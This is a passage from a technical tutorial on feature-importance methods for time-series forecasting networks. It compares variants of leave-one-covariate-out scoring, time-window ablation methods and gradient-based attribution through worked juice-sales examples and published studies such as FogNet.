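$$\text{iLOCO}_{jk} = \psi_j + \psi_k - \psi_{jk},$$

where $\psi_{jk}$ is the LOCO score for removing inputs $j$ and $k$ together. They designed it to find interactions. An interaction between two inputs counts in both single scores but only once in the joint score, so it makes iLOCO positive. Correlation can make it negative, because each input covers for the other until both are gone. For the identical copies, iLOCO is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Little and colleagues therefore suggest that large negative values reveal pairs of inputs that are both important and correlated.

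They tested this on a linear target with ten inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.3 or 0.9. As they increased the effect of the two correlated inputs, iLOCO consistently gave that pair the most negative value. LOCO often failed to rank both inputs at the top, particularly when the correlation was 0.9.

The sign is less informative than this suggests, as the linear formula shows. For two inputs with variance 1,

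$$\text{iLOCO}_{12} = -\rho^2(\beta_1^2 + \beta_2^2) - 2\rho\,\beta_1\beta_2.$$

If $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$, iLOCO is $-\rho^2$, or −0.64 at a correlation of 0.8. A negative value can therefore come from one important input and another that is only a proxy for it. If both weights are 1 and the correlation is −0.5, iLOCO is +0.5, although a linear function has no interactions. This could happen if a chain promotes juice mostly in cold weeks, since promotions and warm weather both raise sales but rarely coincide. The proof that positive values measure interactions does not cover such cases, because it splits the target into uncorrelated parts.

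When the inputs are independent, a positive iLOCO value indicates an interaction, but not what kind. The advert and the display have an iLOCO of 112.5 + 112.5 − 168.75 = 56.25, but a promotion and a holiday that strengthen each other would also have a positive value. To distinguish substitutes from inputs that reinforce each other, the analyst has to look at the forecasts themselves. If the inputs are substitutes, the drops in the forecast from removing each one alone add up to less than the drop from removing both.

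iLOCO also takes a lot of computation. Covering every pair among the 14 variables of the M5 sales data would require 106 trained networks: one with all the inputs, 14 with one missing and 91 with two missing. Little and colleagues offer a shortcut that trains thousands of small models on random subsets of the rows and columns. To make a forecast without inputs $j$ and $k$, it averages the models that happened to receive neither. With 500 inputs and 10,000 examples, this took 194 seconds, compared with 5,481 for ordinary retraining. However, the scores then describe this collection of small models and not the network that the analyst set out to explain. Choosing rows at random also causes the same problem as choosing test weeks at random.

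### Decorrelated LOCO

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, try to remove the effect of correlation from the definition itself. Decorrelated LOCO is the score that input $X$ would have if it were independent of the other inputs $Z$ and the relation between inputs and target stayed the same:

$$\psi_0 = \iint \big(\mu(x,z) - \mu_0(z)\big)^2\, p(x)\,p(z)\,dx\,dz, \qquad \mu_0(z) = \int \mu(x,z)\,p(x)\,dx.$$

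Here $\mu$ is the best possible forecast, and $p(x)$ and $p(z)$ are the separate distributions of $X$ and $Z$. In a linear model, the score is $\beta_1^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1)$. In the two-input example, it stays at 1 however high the correlation is.

The formula averages over every combination of $x$ and $z$, so it has the main problem of marginal replacement. The temperature's decorrelated score is 466 for the first juice network and 646 for the second, although the networks differ only in cold summer weeks that never occurred. No amount of data of the same kind could show which score is right.

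Verdinelli and Wasserman show the same bias in a simulation. The target was five times an input $W$ plus noise, and another input was close to $3W^2$, so most combinations of the two never occurred. The decorrelated score was too low because the random forest had to extrapolate to regions with no data.

Errors in the forecasting model also affect the decorrelated score more than the ordinary LOCO score. Under suitable conditions, the bias in ordinary LOCO is proportional to the square of the model's error, so halving the error cuts the bias to a quarter, whereas the bias in decorrelated LOCO is proportional to the error itself. Correcting this bias is possible in theory but requires estimating how common each combination of inputs is, and this estimate is least accurate when the inputs are strongly correlated. For this reason, Verdinelli and Wasserman describe correcting for correlation as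 "a Faustian bargain", because removing one distortion creates other biases.

One way to make the estimate more stable is to assume that $X$ has a linear effect that doesn't depend on the other inputs, so that $\mu(x,z) = \beta x + f(z)$. The decorrelated score is then $\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)$. This avoids extrapolating with a flexible model, but only because the assumption determines how predictions change with $X$ where data are missing. The assumption would be poor for promotions that work better on holidays.

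Even this approach fails when the inputs are identical, because the data are then consistent with any value of $\beta$. A confidence interval for the decorrelated score would be infinitely wide. Verdinelli and Wasserman think it is better to report that an input's importance is unknown than to report zero, as LOCO does. That seems right for an analyst who wants to know how the target depends on each input, but zero is more useful to a chain deciding whether to pay for a duplicate data feed.

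The measure they finally recommend is a normalised LOCO, which divides the ordinary score by the part of the input's variance that the other inputs do not explain. In a linear model, this cancels the second factor in the formula and leaves $\beta_1^2$. The normalised score avoids impossible combinations of inputs, but it describes only the conditions in which the input varies independently of the others. In the juice example, the temperature varies within a season only in summer, so its unexplained variance averages 4 over the year. The normalised score is 64/4 = 16, the square of four cartons per degree. That slope is correct above 20 °C, but below 20 °C each degree adds only one carton. Dividing by the unexplained variance also magnifies errors when that variance is small. At a correlation of 0.98, an error of 0.01 in the LOCO score becomes 0.25.

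### Disentangled feature importance

Du and colleagues instead credit shared information to every input that carries it. Their method, disentangled feature importance, first converts the inputs into new variables that are independent of one another, so that they can be scored without overlap. It scores each new variable by how much the forecast varies with it, then distributes that score among the original inputs according to how strongly each one changes with the new variable.

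The results are easiest to compare in the linear case. Suppose the target is $X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ is a proxy for $X_1$ with no effect of its own. Both inputs are normally distributed with variance 1.

| Correlation | LOCO for $X_1$ | Decorrelated LOCO for $X_1$ | Disentangled score for $X_1$ | Disentangled score for $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
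| 0.98 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Both kinds of LOCO give $X_2$ zero throughout. The disentangled scores always sum to 1, the variance that the inputs explain, and in this example they equal the Shapley values, but the proxy receives almost half the credit when the correlation is 0.98. Du and colleagues intend this because they want to show which inputs carry the predictive signal, whether or not the target depends on them directly.

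The scores also depend on which of many possible conversions the analyst uses to make the inputs independent. The table uses the one that changes normally distributed inputs least. As the correlation approaches 1, it gives each input half the signal. In an example with two identical inputs, Du and colleagues use a different conversion, in which one new variable equals the shared input and the other is pure noise. Each input then receives the whole signal, so the scores sum to twice the explained variance. They accept that different conversions define different measures, and recommend reporting which conversion was used and checking whether the ranking changes with its settings.

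The method avoids retraining a network for every missing input, and in Du and colleagues' timings it was much faster than decorrelated LOCO or sampled Shapley values. They warn that the conversion is hard to estimate when there are many inputs and few examples, as is usual when an analyst scores every value in a long window separately. They also warn against using the scores to choose inputs. Two copies of the same weather feed would both score highly, but the chain could cancel either one without making its forecasts worse.

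## Removing groups of inputs and stretches of time

A juice network with a 100-day window receives 100 temperatures, most of them close to those of the days before and after. If an analyst removes a single day's temperature, the readings from the two neighboring days still nearly determine it.

A simple model of hourly temperature shows how little one reading adds. Suppose the series has variance 1, a correlation of $\rho$ between one hour and the next, and no other memory of the past. If the nearest remaining readings are $k$ hours away on either side, the share of an hour's variance that they leave unexplained is

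$$\frac{1-\rho^{2k}}{1+\rho^{2k}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.98$, the unexplained share is 2% when only that hour is missing, 24% in the middle of a 23-hour gap and 93% in the middle of a 167-hour gap, an hour short of a week. A single hour's LOCO score can therefore be only 2% of what it would be if the hours were unrelated. The most recent hour has a neighbour on only one side, which leaves 4% unexplained, so it scores about twice as high as an earlier hour with the same weight. Real temperatures also follow a daily cycle, so long gaps are easier to fill than this model implies.

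Fixed-model ablation has a related problem. When a network averages $n$ equal parts, the error scores from removing each part alone sum to only $1/n$ of the score from removing them all, as with the ten near-identical temperatures. Output scores do not shrink this way. Suppose the network forecasts $100 + 4(m-20)$ cartons, where $m$ is the mean temperature of the past seven days, and all seven were at 30 °C. Setting one day to a baseline of 20 °C lowers the forecast by 5.7 cartons, and setting all seven lowers it by 40, so the seven individual output scores sum to the joint score.

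### Cells, variables, windows and physical groups

A cell is one variable at one time step. The analyst can remove cells one at a time or in larger blocks, and this choice changes what the ablation measures.

| Unit removed | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| One cell | Temperature on 3 July | Does the forecast depend on this reading when all the others are available? |
| One variable | Temperature on all 100 days | Does the forecast depend on the temperature record? |
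| A time window | Every variable from 1 to 7 July | Does the forecast depend on what happened that week? |
| A physical group | Temperature, humidity and sunshine on all 100 days | Does the forecast depend on the weather? |

Removing single cells, each holding one variable at one time step, could in principle show both which variables matter and when, whereas removing a whole variable or a whole window can show only one of these. Zhao and colleagues tested this on artificial series with eight variables and 24 time steps. The target was the sum of one variable's average over the three steps centred on step 9, another's average over the three steps centred on step 17, and noise. Methods that scored whole variables or blocks of time could not locate the two periods. Their own cell-by-cell Shapley method placed the centres at 9.4 and 16.4.

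The test favoured single cells because Zhao and colleagues generated each time step independently, so no reading could substitute for its neighbour, as readings usually can in a real series. When they scored networks trained on real weather, electricity and exchange-rate data, the importance of most variables was spread almost evenly over the 24 steps.

*Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (2021) combines two of these units. For each variable, the method reports its overall importance, the time window that matters most, and whether the order of values within that window matters.

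### FogNet

According to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, the geoscience studies it reviewed mention the problem of correlated inputs or try to reduce it, but do not measure it. Experiments on FogNet, a network that forecasts coastal fog, indicate how much the choice of which unit to remove can matter.

FogNet predicts whether visibility at an airport on the Texas coast will be below 6,400 metres in 24 hours' time. Its input is a stack of 384 maps, mostly from a conventional weather model. Each map covers one quantity on a 32-by-32 grid, for a total of 393,216 numbers. The maps form five physical groups: wind; turbulence and specific humidity; the vertical profile of temperature and relative humidity; surface moisture and vertical air motion; and sea-surface temperature. Kamangir, Collins and colleagues (2020) describe the network in *3D Convolutional Deep Learning for Coastal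 Fog Predictions*. It has a separate section for each group and uses dilated convolutions, filters that skip cells so that a few weights can cover a wide area.

Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2023), in *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models*, scored this input in three ways: as five groups, as 384 single maps, and as small square patches within each map. The patches were 8 by 8 cells, which makes 16 per map and 6,144 in total. The researchers used three global methods:

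- Permutation, which they applied to the groups, the maps and the patches.
- Retraining without one group. Each fit took more than two hours, so removing every number separately would have taken about 90 years.
- Shapley values computed on the loss. With five groups there are only 32 combinations to evaluate, but with 384 maps the number is out of reach.

The results depended heavily on the unit permuted. When Krell and colleagues permuted patches and added up the scores, surface moisture and sea-surface temperature dominated, and the temperature and humidity profile had almost no importance. When they permuted single maps, the profile gained some importance. When they permuted whole groups, the five groups' scores were much closer together, and surface moisture fell from first place to last. The poster *Using Grouped Features to Improve Explainable AI Results for Atmospheric AI Models* puts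 the profile's share at about 20% of the predictive skill, whereas the patch scores suggested that FogNet could do without it. Each group would get 20% if all five mattered equally, so the figure does not show that the profile is especially important.

The physics of fog helps explain the difference. Fog often forms under a temperature inversion, in which the air gets warmer with height. It has little relation to the temperature at any one height but depends strongly on the change from one height to the next. The profile group has 108 maps, or 1,728 patches, and replacing one patch leaves the broad shape of the profile intact. If the network averaged the patches and were scored by squared error, the individual patch scores would total 1/1,728 of the group's score.

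FogNet's skill measure probably hides small effects even more. The network forecasts fog only when its output passes a threshold. The main measure, the Peirce score, is the share of fogs it catches minus the share of clear cases in which it raises a false alarm. On the test data it caught 37 of 67 fogs and raised 35 false alarms in 2,161 clear cases, for a score of about 0.54. A patch gets an importance of exactly zero if its removal shifts the output without moving it across the threshold. Missing one more fog lowers the Peirce score by 0.015, so a few cases can decide which patches look important. This may be why three repetitions of the patch test, at 80 hours each, gave very different results for which patches mattered, although the totals for each map were fairly stable.

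Krell and colleagues conclude that FogNet has learned large-scale patterns from the profile. The profile's importance falls steadily from groups to maps to patches, which supports this conclusion, but low patch scores alone do not prove it. If the network needed every part of a pattern, damaging any one patch would give a high score. The patch scores are low because small gaps barely affect the network, which could be recognising a broad shape or using one simple quantity that is present in many patches.

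The evidence that the profile matters at all is stronger. Krell and colleagues report that removing this group would reduce performance considerably, and their earlier ablation study found that all five groups contributed. They are less sure how the groups rank in importance, because permutation, retraining and Shapley values gave different orders. They also assumed that larger groups give more accurate explanations, and acknowledge that they could not confirm this.

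### FIT

Several methods try to score individual time steps while accounting for the information in the other readings. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) introduces FIT ("feature importance in time"), a method for networks that update a predicted probability at every step, such as a hospital patient's risk of death.

FIT reverses the usual procedure. It keeps the reading to be scored and removes all the *other* readings from the latest step. A second network, trained to continue the series, fills the gaps with values that are plausible given the history and the reading that remains. The score is the part of the latest change in the prediction that this one reading can account for:

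$$I_S = \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1,S}).$$

Here $p_t$ is the prediction from all the readings up to step $t$, $p_{t-1}$ is the prediction without the readings from step $t$, and $p_{t-1,S}$ is the prediction from the earlier readings plus only reading $S$ from step $t$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are the same.

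Suppose a network raises its predicted chance that the juice will sell out from 20% to 60% after receiving today's temperature and price. With the temperature alone it would predict 50%, and with the price alone 25%. The temperature then scores 0.36 and the price 0.11, out of a maximum of 0.38.

FIT would give the full score to both of two thermometers that always agree, whereas removing either one might leave the forecast unchanged. It would do so even if the network ignored one of them, a drawback it shares with other forms of conditional replacement.

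Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on simulated series in which the variable that matters changes with a hidden state. They measured how well each method picked out the important readings, on a scale where 1 is perfect. FIT scored only 0.17 and 0.16 in the two tests, but no other method scored above 0.05. In an easier test, where a spike in one variable changed the outcome at once, a method that replaces readings with random values from the data scored 0.93 and FIT scored 0.87.

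### WinIT

FIT considers only the prediction made at the same step as the reading, so it misses delayed effects. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, address this with WinIT, which scores an observation over a window of later predictions. To score one variable at step $a$, WinIT works as follows:

1. Remove the variable from step $a$ up to a later step $b$. Fill the gap with samples from a network that has seen only the readings before $a$, and record how far the prediction at $b$ moves. Call this $i_a^b$.
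2. Put the reading at $a$ back, remove the variable from $a+1$ to $b$, and record the change $i_{a+1}^b$ in the same way.
3. Subtract: $I(a,b) = i_a^b - i_{a+1}^b$. When $b = a$, there is nothing to subtract.
4. Repeat for each $b$ in the window and average the results.

Suppose a heatwave begins on Tuesday, and the analyst wants to explain Thursday's predicted chance of selling out.

| Temperatures removed | Change in Thursday's prediction (percentage points) | Score of the earliest day removed |
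|---|---|---|
| Monday to Thursday | 40 | 0 |
| Tuesday to Thursday | 40 | 35 |
| Wednesday and Thursday | 5 | 3 |
| Thursday | 2 | 2 |

The four scores sum to 40, the joint score for the whole stretch. The scores for a single prediction always sum to the joint score, because each subtraction cancels part of the next. So WinIT divides a joint ablation score among the days.

Tuesday gets most of the credit because its temperature first showed the heatwave. Given that temperature, the second network predicts that the heat will continue and fills in Wednesday and Thursday almost correctly. The table would look much the same if the forecasting network used *only* Thursday's temperature. A WinIT score is therefore better evidence of when information arrived than of which reading the network uses. WinIT also generates the filled-in values from the past alone, so they can clash with the other variables,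 for example by putting a mild Wednesday beside record ice-cream sales.

Leung and colleagues tested WinIT on simulated data in which the outcome changed two steps after a spike. It scored 0.996 on the same scale from 0 to 1. FIT fell from 0.80 without the delay to 0.002 with it, and a version of ordinary ablation fell from 0.94 to 0.005. WinIT needed a window of at least three steps to do well, enough to cover the delay and the current step. On hospital records, removing the 5% of readings that WinIT ranked highest lowered the network's AUC by 0.098, compared with 0.068 for the next best method. AUC here measures how well the network could tell which patients would die, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

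The delay problem is less serious for forecasting networks, because ordinary ablation already scores every past day for every future step. The similarity of neighbouring readings is still a problem, so removing whole stretches of time remains useful.

### WinTSR

Islam and Fox (2025), in *WinTSR*, avoid training a second network. They remove all the variables at one time step and record the total absolute change in the forecast, which gives a time score. They then remove each variable at that step alone and record the same kind of change. The final score of a cell is the product of the two:

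$$\phi_{j,l} = \Delta_{j,l} \times \Delta_l,$$

where $\Delta_{j,l}$ is the change from removing variable $j$ at step $l$, and $\Delta_l$ is the normalised time score. The substitutes are random draws from a normal distribution, which suits standardised inputs but ignores the season and the neighbouring values.

A cell that moves the forecast by 10 cartons on a day with a time score of 1 gets a score of 10, while one that moves it by 12 cartons on a day with a time score of 0.25 gets 3. Multiplying the two numbers favours steps that matter as a whole, but the result is no longer a number of cartons. Multiplying can also hide effects that cancel. If removing a promotion lowers the forecast by 20 and removing the price on the same day raises it by 20, removing both may change nothing. The day's time score would then be zero, and so would the scores of both inputs.

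WinTSR removes only one time step at a time, despite the word "windowed" in its full name. It accounts for variables that duplicate each other on the same day, but not for Tuesday's temperature duplicating Monday's. Islam and Fox tested it with five networks on electricity, traffic and hospital data, and it had the best average rank on all three datasets. Ordinary ablation came second each time. WinTSR requires little extra computation. With 96 time steps and five variables, it needs 576 altered runs, compared with 480 for ordinary ablation.

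### PAX-TS

Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou (2025), in *PAX-TS*, raise or lower the value at one time step by 1%, 5% or 10% instead of removing it. They change the two steps on each side by smaller amounts so that the series stays smooth. For a 10% change, the immediate neighbours move by up to 7.8% and the next ones by up to 3.7%. They then measure the change in a chosen property of the forecast, such as its maximum, its trend or its value at one future step, and divide it by the size of the change in the input.

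The result measures sensitivity to small changes, so it is closer to a gradient than to an ablation score. A network's forecast could change a lot when a week of data is removed but barely change when one day's value shifts by 10%. Percentage changes also can't test a promotion flag that is zero, because they leave it at zero.

The method is more informative about timing. Kreuzer and colleagues changed each input step and recorded the effect on each forecast step. This produced a grid for each of 60 combinations of network and dataset, and they sorted the grids by eye into six patterns.

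| Pattern | Number of cases | Average error (naive forecast = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of positive and negative influence | 5 | 0.29 |
| Diagonal lines across the whole window | 12 | 0.42 |
| Diagonal lines over the last season only | 6 | 0.46 |
| Other | 5 | 0.71 |
| Only the last time step matters | 24 | 0.96 |
| Influence almost all positive or all negative | 8 | 0.97 |

Diagonal lines usually mean that the network has learned a seasonal cycle. On monthly rainfall, the grid for an accurate network had diagonals linking each forecast month to the same month a year earlier, while a much less accurate network relied mostly on the last month. But the averages in the table reflect both the quality of the networks and the difficulty of the data. On exchange rates, no network did much better than the naive forecast, and relying on the last value may be the best available strategy. A grid that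 highlights only the last step is a reason to suspect a network when other networks have found a pattern in the same data.

### Choosing groups in advance

Fourteen variables can form 16,383 different groups, so an analyst who picks groups after seeing the scores can easily find one that looks important by chance. It is better to base the groups on something known beforehand. If the chain might cancel its weather subscription, the group should contain all the data the subscription supplies and any averages calculated from them. A group meant to test whether the network has learned a known mechanism should contain the variables involved in that mechanism, as in FogNet.

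Natural cycles, such as days, are a good starting point for dividing time into blocks. In one of their comparison methods for electricity forecasts, Hertel and colleagues divided the past week's load into seven 24-hour blocks and treated each outside series, such as temperature, as one group. This gave them 13 groups instead of hundreds of hourly values. A block should be long enough that the readings at its edges do not reveal its middle. An event can fall across a boundary, so repeating the test with the boundaries moved by half a block is also worthwhile.

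*GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) instead derives the groups from the data. It puts variables that depend on one another in the same group and starts a new time segment when the distribution of the data shifts. This keeps inputs that can substitute for one another together, but it can merge inputs that the network uses differently. In the artificial test by Zhao and colleagues, the method placed the two important periods at steps 13.0 and 11.5, but they were at 9 and 17.

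Groups of different sizes are hard to compare because adding an input to a group can never lower its true LOCO score, which gives larger groups an advantage. For example, FogNet's profile group has 108 maps and its sea-surface group has only 12. One remedy is to check whether a group scores higher than random groups of the same size.

Nested groups, such as days within weeks within a whole variable, allow comparison of scores at several scales. The comparison is clearest with output scores and a fixed baseline, because if a network simply averaged its inputs, the scores of the parts would add up to the score of the whole. If a week scores 40 and its seven days total 10, the days can substitute for one another. If the days total 90, the network probably uses them in combination. With squared error or a skill score, the parts can total less than the whole even for a simple average, so the FogNet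 results can't show whether information is spread across the inputs or the inputs substitute for one another.

Shuffling the values *within* a group would help show what FogNet learned from the profile. Rearranging the temperatures across heights should reduce the network's skill if it depends on temperature rising with height, but should matter little if it depends only on the average temperature. Some rearranged profiles would be physically impossible, though, so part of any loss of skill could come from the inputs being unlike the training data.

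## Comparison with gradient-based attribution

An analyst can run an ablation with only a network's inputs and outputs. With access to the weights, the analyst can also compute the gradient, the rate at which an output changes as each input changes, using the same software that trains the network. Several popular attribution methods start from this gradient.

### Three scores based on the gradient

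The plain gradient of input $i$ is the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ at the actual input, where $f$ is the forecast for one horizon step. The first juice network forecasts $60 + T + 3\max(T-20, 0)$ cartons, so the gradient of temperature is 4 cartons per degree in a week at 32 °C and 1 carton per degree in a week at 10 °C. The gradient depends on the input's units, and 4 cartons per degree Celsius would be 2.2 cartons per degree Fahrenheit, so ranking temperature against price by their gradients means little.

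Gradient times input converts the slope into cartons by multiplying it by the input's distance from its baseline:

$$(x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Many programs multiply the gradient by the input itself, which amounts to a baseline of zero. With the training mean of 12 °C as the baseline, the score for the 32 °C week is 20 × 4 = 80 cartons, while ablation gives 56. Gradient times input is too high because it uses the slope at 32 °C, which is 4 cartons per degree, for the whole range down to 12 °C, although the slope is only 1 below 20 °C.

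Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the slope over the whole distance. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, move all the inputs together along a straight path from the baseline to their actual values:

$$(x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Between 12 °C and 32 °C, the slope is 1 over 8 of the degrees and 4 over the other 12. The average slope is 2.8, so integrated gradients give a score of 20 × 2.8 = 56, the same as ablation. Unlike ablation, integrated gradients also have the efficiency property, which means that the scores of all the inputs add up to $f(x) - f(b)$.

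The plain gradient measures how the output responds to a very small change in an input, while ablation measures how it responds when the input is removed. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so any extra money should go into the second investment. But if the person has invested 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars to the prediction and the second only 10,000.

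A retailer considering a price cut of a few cents needs something like the gradient. To decide whether to cancel a promotion, the retailer needs the ablation score, because a promotion flag is either on or off and has no meaningful small change. For inputs that vary smoothly, the ablation score divided by $x_i - b_i$ approaches the gradient as the baseline $b_i$ approaches the actual value $x_i$.

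### Computing cost

To compute a gradient, the software runs the network forwards once and then works backwards from one output to the inputs. The backward pass usually takes about twice as long as the forward run. It gives the derivative of that one output with respect to every input, whereas each ablation run shows the effect of one input on every output.

The M5 sales data, with 14 variables, 1,129 separate numbers and a 28-day horizon, show how much this matters for forecasts.

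| Method | One day's forecast | All 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation, number by number | 1,130 runs | 1,130 runs |
| Ablation, variable by variable | 15 runs | 15 runs |
| Gradient, or gradient times input | 1 backward pass | 28 backward passes |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points on the path | 50 backward passes | 1,400 backward passes |

If the network returns nine quantiles per day instead of one value, gradient methods need nine times as many passes, but ablation needs no extra runs. Ablation can therefore be faster than gradient methods for a forecaster with 14 variables. Ancona and colleagues describe ablation as much slower, which is true for image classifiers because their inputs have thousands of pixels and there is usually only one label to explain.

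Instead of computing a gradient for each of the 28 forecasts, the analyst can add them up and take one gradient of the total, though a promotion's effects of +40 in one week and −5 in the next would then partly cancel. Integrated gradients also require no extra passes to score a group of inputs, such as 100 daily temperatures, because the individual scores can be summed, whereas ablation needs a new run for each group. The sum equals the joint ablation score only if the group does not interact with inputs outside it.

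*Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) also describes a forward version of the derivative, which gives the response of every output to one small change in the inputs. Like ablation, it therefore needs a separate run for each change tested. Weather forecasters use the backward version to estimate the impact of individual observations.

Ablation works even on models that have no useful gradient. The forecasts of a decision-tree model such as LightGBM change in steps, so their derivative is zero almost everywhere.

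### Why the methods agree on a linear forecast

Suppose that the forecast is a weighted sum, $f(x) = c + \sum_j w_j x_j$. Ablating input $i$ changes only one term:

$$f(x) - f(x_{-i}, b_i) = w_i x_i - w_i b_i = w_i(x_i - b_i).$$

The derivative with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$ everywhere, so gradient times input is also $w_i(x_i - b_i)$. Integrated gradients average this constant derivative, so they give $w_i(x_i - b_i)$ as well.

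Ancona and colleagues proved this equivalence with a baseline of zero, and included two further methods that pass scores backwards through the network. They also showed that ablation can itself be written as an average gradient:

$$f(x) - f(x_{-i}, b_i) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x_{-i},\, b_i + \alpha(x_i - b_i)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

All three scores therefore multiply the same distance by a slope, and differ only in where they measure the slope. Gradient times input uses the slope at the actual input. Ablation uses the average slope as input $i$ moves and the others stay at their actual values. Integrated gradients use the average slope as every input moves.

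Ancona and colleagues also state that the scores in every possible group of inputs add up to the effect of removing that group only if the network is linear. That condition is too strict for ablation and integrated gradients. If the forecast is a sum of separate curves, $f(x) = \sum_j h_j(x_j)$, both methods give $h_i(x_i) - h_i(b_i)$ whatever the curves' shapes, and the scores add up for any group. Gradient times input has this property only if the curves are straight lines. The additive form is why ablation and integrated gradients agreed on the juice network's 56 cartons.

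Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, tested the methods on a function of this kind, in the benchmark that Krell and colleagues later adapted. They trained a network on 900,000 artificial sea-surface temperature maps, and it explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in another 100,000. Across those test maps, the plain gradient had an average correlation of almost zero with the true contributions, while ablation, gradient times input and integrated gradients all averaged about 0.8.

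Ablating the true function would have given a correlation of exactly 1, so ablation's lower score must come from differences between the network and that function. The plain gradient's near-zero score does not indicate a fault in the gradient either, because the gradient measures sensitivity and the benchmark tested for contributions. A smoothed gradient, averaged over many slightly altered copies of the input, also scored almost zero.

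### Saturation and interactions

Suppose that newspaper adverts add $30\min(1, a)$ cartons to the forecast, where $a$ is the number of adverts in the week. The first advert adds 30 cartons and further adverts add nothing. With three adverts and a baseline of none, the methods give:

- **Ablation:** 30 − 0 = 30.
- **Gradient:** 0, because one advert slightly more or less than three changes nothing. Gradient times input is 3 × 0 = 0.
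- **Integrated gradients:** the slope is 30 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 10 and the score is 3 × 10 = 30.

This flattening of the output around the actual input is called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues use an equivalent function to argue against plain gradients. They require an attribution method to give an input a nonzero score if changing only that input from its baseline value to its actual value changes the output.

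A computer can average the slope only at a limited number of points, so integrated gradients are approximate in practice. The advert's score is 22.5 with four evenly spaced points and 28.8 with 50. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with $f(x) - f(b)$ and using more points if the two don't match.

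Ablation avoids saturation only when a single input causes it. In the earlier example, an advert and a display substitute for each other, and the forecast contains $30\min(1, a+b)$. In a week with both, the ablation scores and the gradients are all zero. Integrated gradients give each input a score of 15, because the slope is 30 for the first half of the path from a week with neither and zero for the rest.

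In the example where the promotion and holiday reinforce each other, the network has learned $100 + 20p + 10h + 15ph$, and both inputs are 1. The promotion's gradient is $20 + 15h = 35$ and the holiday's is $10 + 15p = 25$, so gradient times input matches the ablation scores. Integrated gradients gives lower scores. Both inputs equal $\alpha$ along its path, so the promotion's slope is $20 + 15\alpha$, which averages 27.5, and the holiday's is $10 + 15\alpha$, which averages 17.5. These averages sum to 45, the actual increase over the baseline forecast.

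| Forecast explained | Ablation | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 32 °C, baseline 12 °C | 56 | 80 | 56 |
| Three adverts | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Advert and display | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 and 15 |
| Promotion and holiday | 35 and 25 | 35 and 25 | 27.5 and 17.5 |

Ancona and colleagues conclude that ablation better describes the effect of each input alone, while integrated gradients better captures the combined effect of many inputs. They tested this by removing random groups of inputs from image and text classifiers and comparing the change in output with the sum of the group's scores. For ablation, the correlation was necessarily perfect for single inputs and fell steadily as the groups grew. With a very shallow text network, which behaved almost linearly, all the methods did equally well for nearly every group size.

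### Weaknesses they share

Every formula above except the plain gradient contains $b_i$, so integrated gradients depend on the baseline as much as ablation does, and they too give zero to an input that equals its baseline. Only the plain gradient can be nonzero for such an input. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that conveys no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. Sales forecasts rarely have such a baseline, because a week with no sales is highly unusual.

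Correlated training data also affect both ablation and gradient-based attribution. In the earlier example of networks with two identical inputs, when both inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0, every method gives scores of 3 and −2 for the network with those weights, and 0.5 and 0.5 for the network with equal weights. The scores differ because the networks differ, so switching between these methods cannot remove the difference.

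An input can also get a nonzero score without being related to the target. Suppose a juice chain forecasts online orders from visits to its website, and some visits come from automated programs. If a second input counts the automated visits, a good network will subtract them from the total. All the methods then give this count a negative score, although it is unrelated to how much juice people order. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor because it cancels noise in another input.

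Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived exact attribution scores for two correlated inputs, only one of which carries information about the class. The optimal classifier gives the other input, the suppressor, a weight proportional to $-c\,s_1/s_2$, where $c$ is the correlation of the noise in the two inputs and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the noise levels. The gradient with respect to the suppressor equals that weight. Removing the suppressor raises the squared error by an amount proportional to $c^2 s_1^2$, and permuting it raises the error by exactly twice as much. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists integrated gradients and Shapley values among the other methods that assign importance to suppressors.

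Wilming and colleagues count this as a failure, because they define an important input as one statistically associated with the target. That definition seems too narrow for a forecaster. The chain's forecasts would get worse without the automated-visit count, so LOCO would correctly give the count a positive score. The scores mislead only a reader who takes them to mean that automated visits affect orders.

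### Gradient noise and unfamiliar inputs

Gradients can fluctuate wildly even when the forecast does not. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), a guide to attribution software, attributes this to the strong nonlinearity of most networks. Suppose a network has learned a straight line with a tiny ripple:

$$f(T) = 100 + 2T + 0.1\sin(50T).$$

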